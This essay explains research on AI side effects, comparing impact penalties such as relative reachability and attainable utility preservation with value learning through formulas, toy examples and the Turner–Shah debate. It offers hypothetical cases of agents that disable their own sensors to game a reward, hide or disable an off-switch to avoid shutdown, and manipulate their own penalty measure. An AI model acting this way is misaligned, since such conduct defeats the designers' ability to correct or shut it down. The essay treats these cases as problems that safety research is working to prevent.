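# Impact Measures and Value Learning: Whether They Are Distinct, and What Follows for Attainable Utility Penalties

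## Side effects, impact penalties and value learning

Impact measures and value learning are two approaches to keeping an AI system from doing harm that its designers forgot to rule out. In value learning, the system works out what people want and acts on the result. An impact measure quantifies how much an action changes the world, so that designers can penalize large changes without first settling which changes people mind. People began to dispute whether the two approaches are distinct in September 2018, when the researcher Alex Turner published *Towards a New Impact Measure*. It proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a wide range of goals and is designed to need no knowledge of human values. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the proposal in his alignment newsletter, doubted that any measure designed to work without that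 knowledge could be both safe and useful, because impact and values seemed to him too different. Two features of AUP might narrow the gap. It gives the agent an incentive not to change the chance that people shut it down, and it checks whether each action serves the agent's task. Shah replied that if these features were strong, he would withdraw his objection, but he would then think of AUP as value learning.

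### What a reward function leaves out

The dispute concerns reinforcement learning agents. At each step, such an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called a reward, which is calculated by a reward function. Training pushes the agent towards the behaviour that earns the largest total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones.

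*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose delivery earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.95 for each step the robot takes. The straight path takes six steps and is worth 0.735, while the path around the vase takes eight and is worth 0.663. The straight path is worth about 0.07 more, and the difference would be the same if a sleeping cat lay there instead of the vase, because the reward function has no term for either.

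Subtracting reward for a broken vase would protect vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every such disruption in advance. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent that maximizes it may do serious damage for a tiny gain on its task.

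This is a case of reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward function that designers wrote and what they wanted. Here the designers left the vase out of the reward function. A mismatch can also occur when the reward function does mention what the designers care about, but the robot can score well without achieving it. Amodei and colleagues also described a cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none.

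A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows why the task's requirements matter by comparing breaking a vase with making an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but an omelette requires broken eggs, whereas the robot can walk around the vase. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has argued on the podcast AXRP that many imagined AI catastrophes are also side effects. An AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible would produce a very large side effect if it converted the Earth into paperclips along the way.

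### Filling in the preferences, or doing without them

Value learning tries to supply what the reward function omits. Shah and colleagues give an example in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). A robot enters a room where Alice has been moving around and a fragile vase stands intact in the middle. If Alice hadn't cared about the vase, she would probably have walked through it by now. To formalise this inference, the robot's algorithm calculates, for each reward function Alice might have had, how likely her behaviour was to leave the room in its present state, summing over the pasts that could have led there. In the simulation, the robot reached its goal without breaking the vase, although its reward function included no penalty for breaking it.

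*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same idea to a case where nothing would break, a pristine carpet beside a paved path. The robot should infer that people have been avoiding the carpet, and avoid it too. Footprints are a trivial physical change, but the robot stays off because of what it has concluded about people. Shah and colleagues also used their method to learn tasks that the robot should actively perform, which no penalty on change could teach it. The method's weakness is that the evidence can be poor. If Alice never had a reason to cross the middle of the room, the robot can learn very little about her from the intact vase.

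More recent work draws on observing people's behaviour as well as the state in which they leave a room. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) presents a test built on 290 household preferences, such as filling a glass only halfway, putting perishables in the fridge, or cleaning a surface before setting things on it. Each of its 5,000 cases gives the system three unlabelled demonstrations, then a vague instruction in a new scene. The demonstrations contain more than one regularity, so the system also has to work out which regularity the instruction calls for.

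An impact penalty leaves the missing preferences missing. It subtracts from the agent's reward an amount proportional to how much the agent has changed things, whether or not anybody minds. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, given the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The function $d$ measures the distance between the resulting state $s_{t+1}$ and a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance counts. For the robot with the box, even a modest penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the 0.07 it gains from the straight path, so it walks around the vase. The cook's reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. A flat prohibition on irreversible change would have ruled out the omelette however large the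 reward.

The penalty applies both to breaking the eggs, which was intended, and to breaking the vase, which was not. Only the size of the task reward makes the robot treat them differently, so a robot with a large enough bonus for speed would still break the vase.

That crudeness is part of the appeal. Krakovna has called work on side effects a "minimalistic" form of value alignment, because human values are complicated and a rule of thumb like "keep your impact low" may be easier to capture than everything people want. Turner was more ambitious, writing that with a safe impact measure, even very intelligent agents with the wrong goals would do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things."

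### Compared with what?

A penalty on change needs a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work, which is the natural first choice, the agent resists every source of change, including other people, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent has an unrelated errand. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to knock the dish off the belt.

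The inaction baseline, the predicted outcome if the agent does nothing, avoids this. The penalty applies only to differences from that prediction. The person eats the sushi in the prediction too, so the agent receives no penalty for the empty belt.

It also creates a problem that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. An agent might be rewarded for lifting a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. In the predicted world without the agent, the vase breaks, so an agent that rescues it keeps being penalized for the difference. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues credit Turner with the remedy, which is to predict afresh at every step what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each change, when it acts. To catch delayed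 effects, such as a vase that the agent sets on the belt and that breaks two steps later, the designers run both versions of the world forward and compare them as they go.

In a grid world, "doing nothing" is one of the available moves. Elsewhere the phrase is vaguer. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops, which may not count as doing nothing. There is also the less technical question of why inaction should be a good standard at all. Shah and colleagues answered that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so an agent is more likely to spoil it by acting than by doing nothing. The same observation let their robot learn from Alice's vase. The penalty relies on this observation too, but doesn't use it to infer preferences, so it protects the present arrangement without distinguishing the parts people care about from the rest.

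### Relative reachability

After fixing the baseline, the designer still has to choose $d$, the measure of distance. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues chose in 2018, is the simplest worked example of a measure that depends on no preferences. It penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

The reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$, written $R(x;y)$, is a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, 0 if no course of action leads there, and in between it can shrink with every step that the quickest route requires. The penalty compares the agent's current state $s_t$ with the baseline state $s'_t$ across the whole set $S$ of possible states:

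$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

For each state the formula takes the loss in reachability, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results.

In a toy case, the robot can stand on any of ten squares, a vase beside one of them is either whole or broken, and the penalty depends only on which states the robot can reach, not on the number of steps. That makes twenty states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all of them. Once it is broken, the robot can no longer reach the ten states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. Walking incurs no penalty, since the robot can always walk back. With $\beta$ set to 1, the penalty for breaking the vase far exceeds the 0.07 gained by taking the straight path.

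Earlier methods asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, and this misses the scale of the damage. An agent that has broken one vase cannot get back, and neither can an agent that has broken a hundred, so both pay the maximum. Relative reachability tells them apart. Add a second vase to the toy room and there are forty states: breaking one vase costs 0.5 and breaking both costs 0.75. (The second costs less than the first, a quirk of averaging over states that few owners of vases would share.)

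Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route that leaves it movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting position. The older measure therefore gave both routes the maximum penalty, whatever the baseline, so the agent had no reason to take the longer one. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more. Combined with the step-by-step inaction baseline, it avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to scale, the three faults the experiments tested for. These worlds are very small, and Krakovna and colleagues regarded passing such tests as a bare minimum and did not claim to have solved the side effects problem.

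If someone can mend the broken vase, states with a whole vase remain reachable, but only after a repair. If reachability shrinks with the number of steps, the agent still receives a penalty for the delay.

This calculation requires a list of states and a model of which actions lead from one state to another, but not the vase's value. The robot's penalty would still be 0.5 if a jam jar had been in the same spot.

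### Value-laden and value-agnostic

Shortly before he proposed AUP, Turner listed the properties he wanted an impact measure to have. He later gave up grading measures by this list, but one item on it contains the terms used in the dispute with Shah: the measure should be value-agnostic, not value-laden. Turner quoted a definition of "value-laden" that comes from the entry *Value-laden* on Arbital, an online reference site to which the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed heavily. Under this definition, a category is value-laden "when it passes through human goals and desires", so that an agent could not reliably tell what belongs in it without a lot of complicated information about those goals and how to apply them.

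The entry's first example is a cure for cancer that should have no important side effects. A 5 percent rise in a thyroid-stimulating hormone probably doesn't matter, but a 5 percent rise in serotonin matters a lot if it markedly changes the patient's emotional state. An AI system could predict both effects perfectly and still be unable to identify which was important, because that depends on what people care about.

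"Impact" without the adjective might be easier to specify. Arbital's *Low impact* describes the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core, which an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training. The broad category includes every change that people care about and many that they don't, but that breadth can make it simpler, much as "every possible book" is a shorter description than the text of any one book. A measure this broad can also raise too many false alarms. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, required a safe measure to capture every change that a human might care about, with few enough false alarms that some plans still count as low impact.

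A value-agnostic measure is one that a designer can compute without any information about human goals. Turner's example is the share of initially accessible states that are still accessible, which is similar to relative reachability and requires only a model of which states can be reached from which. Turner contrasted this with a neural network that takes descriptions of two states and outputs a number for how much "bad change" lies between them. The network has to learn what counts as "bad", and any error in what it learns about people's preferences becomes an error in the penalty.

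The line between impact penalties and value learning is slightly blurred in practice. Someone has to decide what counts as a state, and Amodei and colleagues noted that this decision can determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. A designer who leaves the fan's position out of the description has already judged that it doesn't matter. But this choice builds in far less information about human preferences than training a network to recognize bad change does. The amount matters because designers want an impact penalty to protect them when value learning fails.

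## How attainable utility preservation computes its penalty

Attainable utility preservation tracks how well an agent could still achieve a range of goals, most of which nobody has asked it to pursue, whereas relative reachability tracks which states of the world the agent can still reach. Turner published two versions of the calculation. The 2018 version, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, describes an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. The shorter 2019 version suits an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. In both, the agent compares what it could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing, and its score falls in proportion to the difference.

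### Attainable utility in the 2018 version

In the 2018 version, a goal is a function $u$ that assigns a score between 0 and 1 to a record of the agent's actions and observations. The attainable utility of that goal is the best score the agent could expect over the next $m$ steps if it took a particular action now and then did everything it could for the goal. With the steps numbered from 0 (now) to $m$ (the horizon), Turner's formula amounts to

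$$Q_u(h\,a_0) = \mathbb{E}_{o_0}\Big[\max_{a_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{o_1}\Big[\cdots\max_{a_m}\,\mathbb{E}_{o_m}\big[u(a_0 o_0 \ldots a_m o_m)\big]\Big]\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations so far, $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $o_k$ is the observation that follows it. Each $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible observations, weighted by their probabilities under the agent's world model. The alternating averages and maxima describe an agent that receives an observation, picks the action with the highest expected $u$, and repeats this until the horizon.

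Suppose a goal scores 1 if the robot is holding a cup at the horizon and 0 otherwise. If a cupboard within reach has a 90 percent chance of containing a cup, the goal's attainable utility is 0.9, even if the robot never goes near the cupboard. Turner compared utility to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars that person could earn within a year by acting optimally.

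The penalty measures changes in the agent's own abilities. Turner considered measuring what people could achieve instead, but he thought that would be complicated and believed that using the agent's abilities as a proxy led to better behaviour. With this proxy, the designer also doesn't need a model of what people want.

### Adding up the differences

To find the penalty for one action in a plan, the agent works out the attainable utility of every goal with the action and without it, and adds up the differences:

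$$\text{Penalty}(a) = \sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\big]\Big|$$

The vertical bars mark an absolute value, so a rise and an equal fall count the same. The sum runs over every goal that a computer program could score. The weight $2^{-\ell(u)}$ halves with each extra bit in the program's length $\ell(u)$, so simple goals dominate the total. Turner acknowledged that no real system could compute this sum.

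The two histories in the formula differ by a single action. If the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down, the penalty for walking comes from comparing "open, walk, wait" with "open, wait, wait". The agent opens the door in both, so it isn't penalized again for opening it. It waits out the rest of the plan in both, so that slow consequences have time to appear. Some effects fade during the wait, such as a temporary improvement the agent makes to itself. Turner therefore had the agent calculate the penalty a second time, starting immediately after the action, and use whichever figure was larger.

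Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so later actions can't reduce the total, and the agent has no reason to offset what it has already done. It might still arrange things in advance so that a later action incurs a smaller penalty, one of several tricks Turner hoped to block with intent verification.

### One paperclip as the unit of impact

A raw penalty of 0.003 means little by itself. To give it a scale, Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the unit of impact. To keep the unit no larger than the impact of one paperclip, the agent re-estimates this penalty at every step and keeps the smallest nonzero value it has found. Turner also suggested taking the minimum over fifty similar small actions, in case making a paperclip happened to have an unusually large impact.

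Designers then choose a budget of $N$ units. Writing $u_A$ for the primary goal, the agent judges a plan by the score left after the penalty:

$$u'_A(h) = u_A(h) - \sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{\text{Penalty}(a_{t+k})}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}$$

With a budget of 100 units, for instance, a plan that scores 0.9 on the primary goal and uses 30 units has a net score of 0.6. A plan that uses more than 100 units has a net score below zero, since no plan can score more than 1 on the primary goal. Doing nothing carries no penalty and can't score below zero, so the agent would choose it over such a plan.

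An agent could cheat by enlarging the unit, so Turner set a flat penalty of 1.01, just above the highest possible score, for any action that the agent expects to enlarge it. If the unit is ever zero, the same penalty applies to everything except inaction, so the agent stops acting. The agent could also exceed its impact limit by making a new plan after each old one and restarting the count. To prevent this, the agent carries past penalties forward through a long epoch (Turner's example was 100 years), as long as its plan includes any action other than inaction.

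Turner worked through a small example with a budget of one unit, where the unit is 0.5. A robot can knock over a bucket, which paints the next square red, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its primary goal is a painted square. The penalty sums over four equally weighted goals: the square painted, the square unpainted, the robot in the closet and the robot outside it. At the start, the robot could fully achieve any one of them. Once it has knocked over the bucket, it can no longer keep the square unpainted, so the penalty is 1/4. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1/2, so the robot's net score is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If it entered the closet, it could neither paint the square nor get out. It would lose two of the four goals and have a net score of −1, so it paints the square and then stops.

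The budget limits an agent's impact but doesn't fix its output. Turner thought that an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware would have roughly the same budget as a weaker one, but might make several times as many paperclips with it.

### Why gains count as well as losses

One early reader of the proposal asked why helping a goal should be penalized as much as harming it. People rarely complain when someone accidentally becomes better able to achieve their goals. Turner started from "bad impact", which he took to mean a decrease in the ability to achieve goals. Without the word "bad", impact is any change in that ability, including an increase.

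The practical reason to penalize gains as well as losses is that a dangerous agent may gain abilities before it destroys anything. Turner distinguished two ways of departing from inaction. An agent can spend resources on one goal and have less left for the others, which is an ordinary opportunity cost and shows up as a loss. It can also acquire money, hardware or better general-purpose algorithms, which make it more capable of achieving almost any goal and show up as a gain. A penalty on losses alone would miss these gains, which reflect instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means.

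Suppose, for example, that a factory robot predicts that people will switch it off unless it hides. If it hides, it keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so all the changes relative to doing nothing are gains. A penalty only on losses would not discourage hiding, but AUP penalizes any change, so hiding incurs a large penalty. This is the source of AUP's approval incentive. Turner made the same point when a commenter asked whether AUP would penalize an agent more for seizing control or for letting people put it in a box. He replied that seizing control carries the heavier penalty if people are going to put the agent in the box anyway.

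Because of this choice, AUP also penalizes harmless improvements. A robot that mends a lift can receive as large a penalty as a robot that breaks one. Another commenter worried that the rule could "cripple" an agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety required. A button that shuts the agent down might be a signal from its supervisor, which it should respect, or a mere obstacle, which it should remove, but the penalty is the same in both cases. The commenter argued that the agent would need to know where the obstacle came from to behave correctly in each case. That is information about people's intentions, which AUP was supposed to work without.

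### The 2019 version

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the sum over all computable goals with a short list, and attainable utilities over whole histories with Q-values. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP (2021), explained a Q-value as a measure of how well you can achieve your goal if you take a certain action in a certain state. More exactly, it is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. It satisfies

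$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_R(s',a')\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward function, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which was 0.95 for the robot with the box. Reinforcement learning agents already learn quantities like this for their own task. An AUP agent learns one set for each auxiliary goal too.

The designer supplies a finite list of auxiliary reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_n$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

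$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

and the reward that the agent maximizes is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

One choice for $\text{Scale}(s)$ is the sum of the auxiliary Q-values after inaction, if the auxiliary rewards are all positive. The coefficient $\lambda$ replaces the budget and works in the opposite direction, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. Turner and colleagues described it loosely as the designer's belief about how far the primary reward might be misspecified. An action that reduced every auxiliary Q-value to zero would have a penalty equal to the scale, so it would lower the agent's reward by exactly $\lambda$.

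Relative reachability is a special case of this scheme in which the agent has one auxiliary goal for each possible state, namely being in that state, and the penalty counts only losses. Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, whereas AUP needs only one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal.

### The vase again, with numbers

In an example with illustrative figures, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in its way, and each whole route counts as one action. Breaking the vase saves time and earns a reward of 1.00, while going round it earns 0.95. The robot has three auxiliary goals, which might be cleaning the floor, displaying flowers and charging its battery.

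| | Do nothing | Break the vase | Walk round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, goal 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Q-value, goal 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Q-value, goal 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Divided by 1.60 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.00625 |
| Primary reward | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Net score with λ = 1 | 0 | 0.925 | 0.944 |

The scale is 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.30, or 1.60. Breaking the vase changes the first goal's Q-value by 0.02 and the second's by 0.10, so the penalty is 0.12 / 1.60, or 0.075, and the robot's net score is 0.925. The penalty for walking round the vase is less than 0.01. The longer route scores about 0.02 higher overall, so the robot leaves the vase alone. If breaking the vase had raised the second goal's Q-value to 0.60 instead of lowering it to 0.40, the net score would have been the same.

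The margin depends on the coefficient. With these figures, the robot breaks the vase whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.73.

The scaled penalty also depends on how the designer writes the auxiliary rewards. Doubling them all doesn't change it, because the differences and the scale both double. But adding a positive constant to each raises the Q-values, and therefore the scale, without changing the differences between Q-values or the best way to pursue any of the three goals. If this raised every Q-value in the table by 0.40, the scale would be 2.80 and the net scores would be 0.957 for breaking the vase and 0.946 for walking round it, so the robot would break the vase. Turner and colleagues also allowed a scale that avoids this problem by using the penalty for some mild action, which is a simpler form of the paperclip device.

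Comparing Q-values after a single step can also miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues considered an agent that will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and whose only auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, the goal's Q-value is 250 if the agent disables the switch at once. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so the Q-value of doing nothing is 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, although doing so makes a difference of 250 compared with letting the shutdown happen. As in the 2018 version, the remedy is to let both courses of action run for several steps before comparing the Q-values.

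### Can an agent avoid the penalty altogether?

Turner wanted to show that no plan could advance the primary goal while leaving every other ability unchanged. He offered a "no free attainable utility" theorem: if an action changes the attainable utility of the primary goal, relative to doing nothing, it also changes that of at least one other goal.

His proof is that if an action makes the primary goal more attainable, it must raise the probability of some observation that scores highly for that goal. That observation also scores highly for other goals, and at least one of them must also have become more attainable.

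Turner had posted the proposal on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout, and a commenter there objected to the proof. The term "high-scoring" has no definition in it, and an action that makes a good observation more likely may make a bad one more likely as well. The commenter added that the conclusion is easy to reach by another route, because the theorem allows every computable goal. Take a goal that gives a score of 1 to any history in which the agent takes the action at this point and 0 to any history in which it does nothing. Its attainable utility is 1 after the action and 0 after inaction, whatever the action does to the world. The construction works equally well for smashing a vase and for blinking a light. (Halving all the primary goal's scores would do too, since the result is technically a different function.)

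So the theorem is true but gives very little protection. It guarantees a change in the attainability of some goal, but puts no lower limit on the size of the change or on the goal's weight. A goal that picks out one particular history generally takes a long program to specify, so under Turner's weighting it would contribute almost nothing to the penalty.

Turner recognized part of this. He wrote that the theorem was not enough to show that AUP would penalize every objectively impactful action, but he argued informally that it would. If an action is impactful for reasons that don't rest on human values, he reasoned, those reasons are probably simple, so many goals will share them and the penalty will be substantial. He also expected the unit of impact to cancel out any penalty for acting at all, because making a paperclip incurs that penalty too. Both arguments concern the sum over all computable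 goals. In the 2019 version, the one goal whose attainability changes may be missing from the designer's list, in which case the agent incurs no penalty.

### What people have to supply

An AUP agent can learn its model of the world and its Q-values from experience, but people have to provide the primary goal, the auxiliary goals, the null action and the budget.

The primary goal is an attempt to write down what somebody wants, and AUP is designed on the assumption that this attempt may have failed. When Turner claimed to do without human preferences, he was referring to the measure of impact. He marked AUP as value-agnostic on his list of desired properties, and he counted among its successes that it required no "notion of human preferences" and no hard-coded or trained trade-offs.

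For the auxiliary goals, this claim is clearest in the idealized version, which includes every computable goal, so nobody has to choose among them. In practice somebody does, and Turner expected that near-term agents would need goals related to the things they should be careful with. A factory robot might have goals related to cleaning and stacking pallets. He maintained that this still required no list of side effects and no judgement about which effects were bad. For more advanced agents he thought a random set would do, because power helps with nearly everything, and the 2019 experiments used random goals in small grid worlds. The choice of goals can still determine what the agent does. If the designer of the vase robot had left out the second goal, the scale would have been 1.10 and the net scores 0.982 for breaking the vase and 0.95 for walking round it. The designer needn't have thought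 about vases to include that goal, but without it the robot would break the vase.

Turner treated the null action as a given feature of the agent's environment that involves no human preferences. A commenter questioned this, because someone has to decide what people would regard as the default, and the agent then has to predict its consequences. Those might include programmers being confused about why their system had switched itself off. Turner listed AUP's heavy reliance on such hypothetical comparisons among its flaws. He also left open whether the planning horizon and epoch length could be set automatically.

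The budget was the exception to his claim, because Turner wrote that he saw no "non-value-laden means" of finding the lowest level of impact that would be both workable and safe. He proposed starting with a very small $N$ and raising it slowly until the system became useful, then stopping. The researcher Abram Demski warned him that greedy people would abuse this procedure, and Turner agreed. Turner and colleagues suggested a similar procedure for the 2019 version, lowering $\lambda$ until the agent does its job.

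*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and tunes $\lambda$ automatically while the system runs. It uses a statistical technique that guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Designers no longer have to guess $\lambda$, but someone has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

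## The argument that no value-free measure is both safe and useful

With AUP, designers have to find a budget large enough for the agent to do its job but too small for serious harm. Shah doubted that such a budget exists for any measure that ignores human values. Commenting on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he named three properties that he thought were hard to combine. An objective measure doesn't depend on values, which is what Turner meant by value-agnostic. A safe measure rules out every catastrophic plan. A non-trivial measure still lets the agent do some useful things.

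An impact measure can have any two of the three properties of being value-free, safe and useful. A penalty of zero for every action requires no knowledge of values and leaves the agent free to be useful, but it prevents nothing. A penalty that always outweighs the reward also requires no knowledge of values, and it is safe because the agent never acts. A measure that contained an accurate account of what people want could be both safe and useful, but designers would have to solve value learning first.

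Shah put the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the discussion with Turner, he wrote that no impact measure could have all three properties. He added that he believed this but hadn't proved it, or given an argument strong enough that everyone should mostly believe it. In his March 2019 newsletter, he predicted a strong trade-off, in which objectivity and safety come at the expense of usefulness, and said that work on impact measures had not yet dealt with it. Turner eventually gave up his own list of desired properties, but he thought Shah's three were "about right".

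### How much changes and how much people mind

Shah's claim depends on the premise that how much an action changes the world and how much people mind the change are different quantities, as in Arbital's example of the cancer cure.

Neither Shah nor Turner wrote down what the three properties jointly require, but it fits in one line. Suppose the measure gives each plan $p$ an impact $I(p)$, and the agent may carry out any plan whose impact is within the budget. For safety, the budget has to be smaller than the impact of the mildest catastrophe. For usefulness, it has to cover at least one way of doing each task that people want done. A suitable budget exists only if

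$$\max_{t \in T}\;\min_{p \in P_t} I(p) \;<\; \min_{c \in C} I(c)$$

where $T$ is the set of tasks, $P_t$ is the set of plans that accomplish task $t$, and $C$ is the set of catastrophic plans. The left side is the impact of the most demanding task, done as gently as possible. The right side is the smallest impact that any catastrophe has. Human values determine which plans belong in $C$ and which tasks belong in $T$, but they play no part in calculating $I$.

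Suppose the lowest-impact ways of doing three tasks have impacts of 10, 30 and 60 units, and the smallest catastrophe has an impact of 40. An impact budget of 35 is safe and allows two of the tasks. If people also regarded some 5-unit event as a catastrophe, no safe budget would allow any of the three tasks.

The premise alone doesn't establish Shah's conclusion, because a threshold on one quantity can still limit another. A car's speed doesn't measure the harm it does, but a car that can't exceed 10 kilometres an hour will rarely kill anyone. Turner only needs catastrophes to have large impacts and useful tasks to have smaller ones, so Shah needs some reason to expect catastrophes with small impacts or useful tasks with large ones.

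One reason to expect useful tasks to have large impacts comes from an answer, apparently by Daniel Filan, that Shah later cited to illustrate the intuition behind his position. A computer that does anything important gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually changes the weather. People wait for its results, so they meet at different times and have different children. In physical terms, every useful plan changes the world a great deal. A measure could ignore such changes only if it described the world in nearly the terms people use to judge it. The author suggested that finding such a description would take about as much human input as value learning, and that anyone who had it could do value learning and drop the impact measure. He called this more of an impression than a belief.

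### A world that minded losing at Go

Shah first argued that a catastrophe can have a small impact by imagining people with different values. He had proposed that an impact measure should rule out every scenario in which humanity goes extinct, while allowing most of what people used AI for in 2018. He considered this a weak standard, but doubted that a measure with no knowledge of values could meet it. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals at the board game Go, would have been a catastrophe. A value-agnostic measure would give AlphaGo the same impact in that world as in ours.

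Turner replied that the example depended on values and that AlphaGo arguably had a minuscule objective impact. Shah answered that this was his point, because a measure by which the impact was minuscule would have let the catastrophe happen. He also suspected that people in that world would have had arguments that AlphaGo was clearly high-impact. If he is right, we may be confident that disasters are high-impact partly because we dislike them.

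Turner later gave a better answer in the thread. A low-impact agent could beat people at a game and still leave them able to beat it, for example by switching it off. A single defeat would be an irrecoverable loss only to people whose goal was never to lose, and he thought human goals were "simply not of this form". Real catastrophes, unlike benign events, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. In what appears to be his reply, Shah agreed that the example was a bit extreme and that it was probably reasonable to assume people have no such goals.

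On this answer, the measure's safety depends on a fact about human values, that the outcomes people dread most also leave them unable to pursue their other goals. In the world of the Go example, this is false. The formula itself still contains no values, so it remains value-agnostic in Turner's sense.

Turner also acknowledged that the penalty for playing Go depends on how the agent models its surroundings. If the agent represents itself as a program running on a computer in the wider world, winning a game hardly changes what it can do. If it models only the board, winning changes what it can do much more, and designers would probably have to keep raising the budget until the agent played as well as they wanted.

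### A penalty that permits only inaction

Shah next considered a deliberately bad impact measure. If the agent can earn at most 1 for its task and doing nothing earns 0, a flat penalty of 1.01 on every action except doing nothing keeps it idle forever. Shah judged that this penalty had all but one of the sixteen properties on Turner's list. It requires no information about human values, it works with any goal in any environment, and it gives the agent no reason to offset its effects. Turner also wanted penalties to grow with the size and irreversibility of an impact, which a flat penalty arguably doesn't do. Shah counted these properties as met because an agent that never acts never has a large or irreversible impact.

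The property it lacked was "natural kind", Turner's name for having a central idea that is universal, crisply defined and intuitively right. Turner pointed out that this property was on the list for a reason. Shah answered that "any action that's different from inaction is impactful" seemed more natural to him than penalizing gains as well as losses, but he told Turner not to take that intuition seriously. He was arguing that people can disagree about what is natural, while a penalty that stops the agent from doing anything is plainly bad. Turner said he was thinking of adding a property to the list.

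The flat penalty exposed a gap in Turner's list, but it doesn't show that usefulness is incompatible with the other properties. Shah had more specific evidence that AUP might have the same defect, based on AUP's rule against actions that enlarge the unit of impact. Almost any action might slightly raise or lower the agent's estimate of that unit. Shah therefore expected the rule to forbid about half of all actions, which would be a serious problem for an agent that has few actions to choose from and takes them in small steps. If a plan requires ten particular steps and each independently has an even chance of being allowed, the whole plan has about a one in a thousand chance of being allowed.

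Turner called this "a great point". He said he had concentrated on making sure AUP allowed nothing bad, and that he didn't expect it to be too hard to relax the rules in certain ways while keeping the agent safe.

### Designing an elder-care robot

When Shah suggested that AUP might be useless, Turner replied that nobody had yet named a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. AUP rules out some plans for reaching a goal, but the goal is unattainable only if AUP rules out all of them. For example, a robot that may not break the vase can still cross the room. The left side of the inequality contains a minimum because the agent needs only one plan with low enough impact for each task.

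Shah then suggested, though he said he made the claim only weakly, that AUP could not "design an elder-care robot" in a low-impact way. If it could, he thought, an AUP agent would carry out a catastrophic plan for some other primary goal. His main reason was the premise that impact and values differ. He added that AUP penalizes everything by an amount that is hard to predict, and that a design for an elder-care robot might help people design an unaligned AGI, meaning a system with general, human-level abilities and goals that conflict with theirs.

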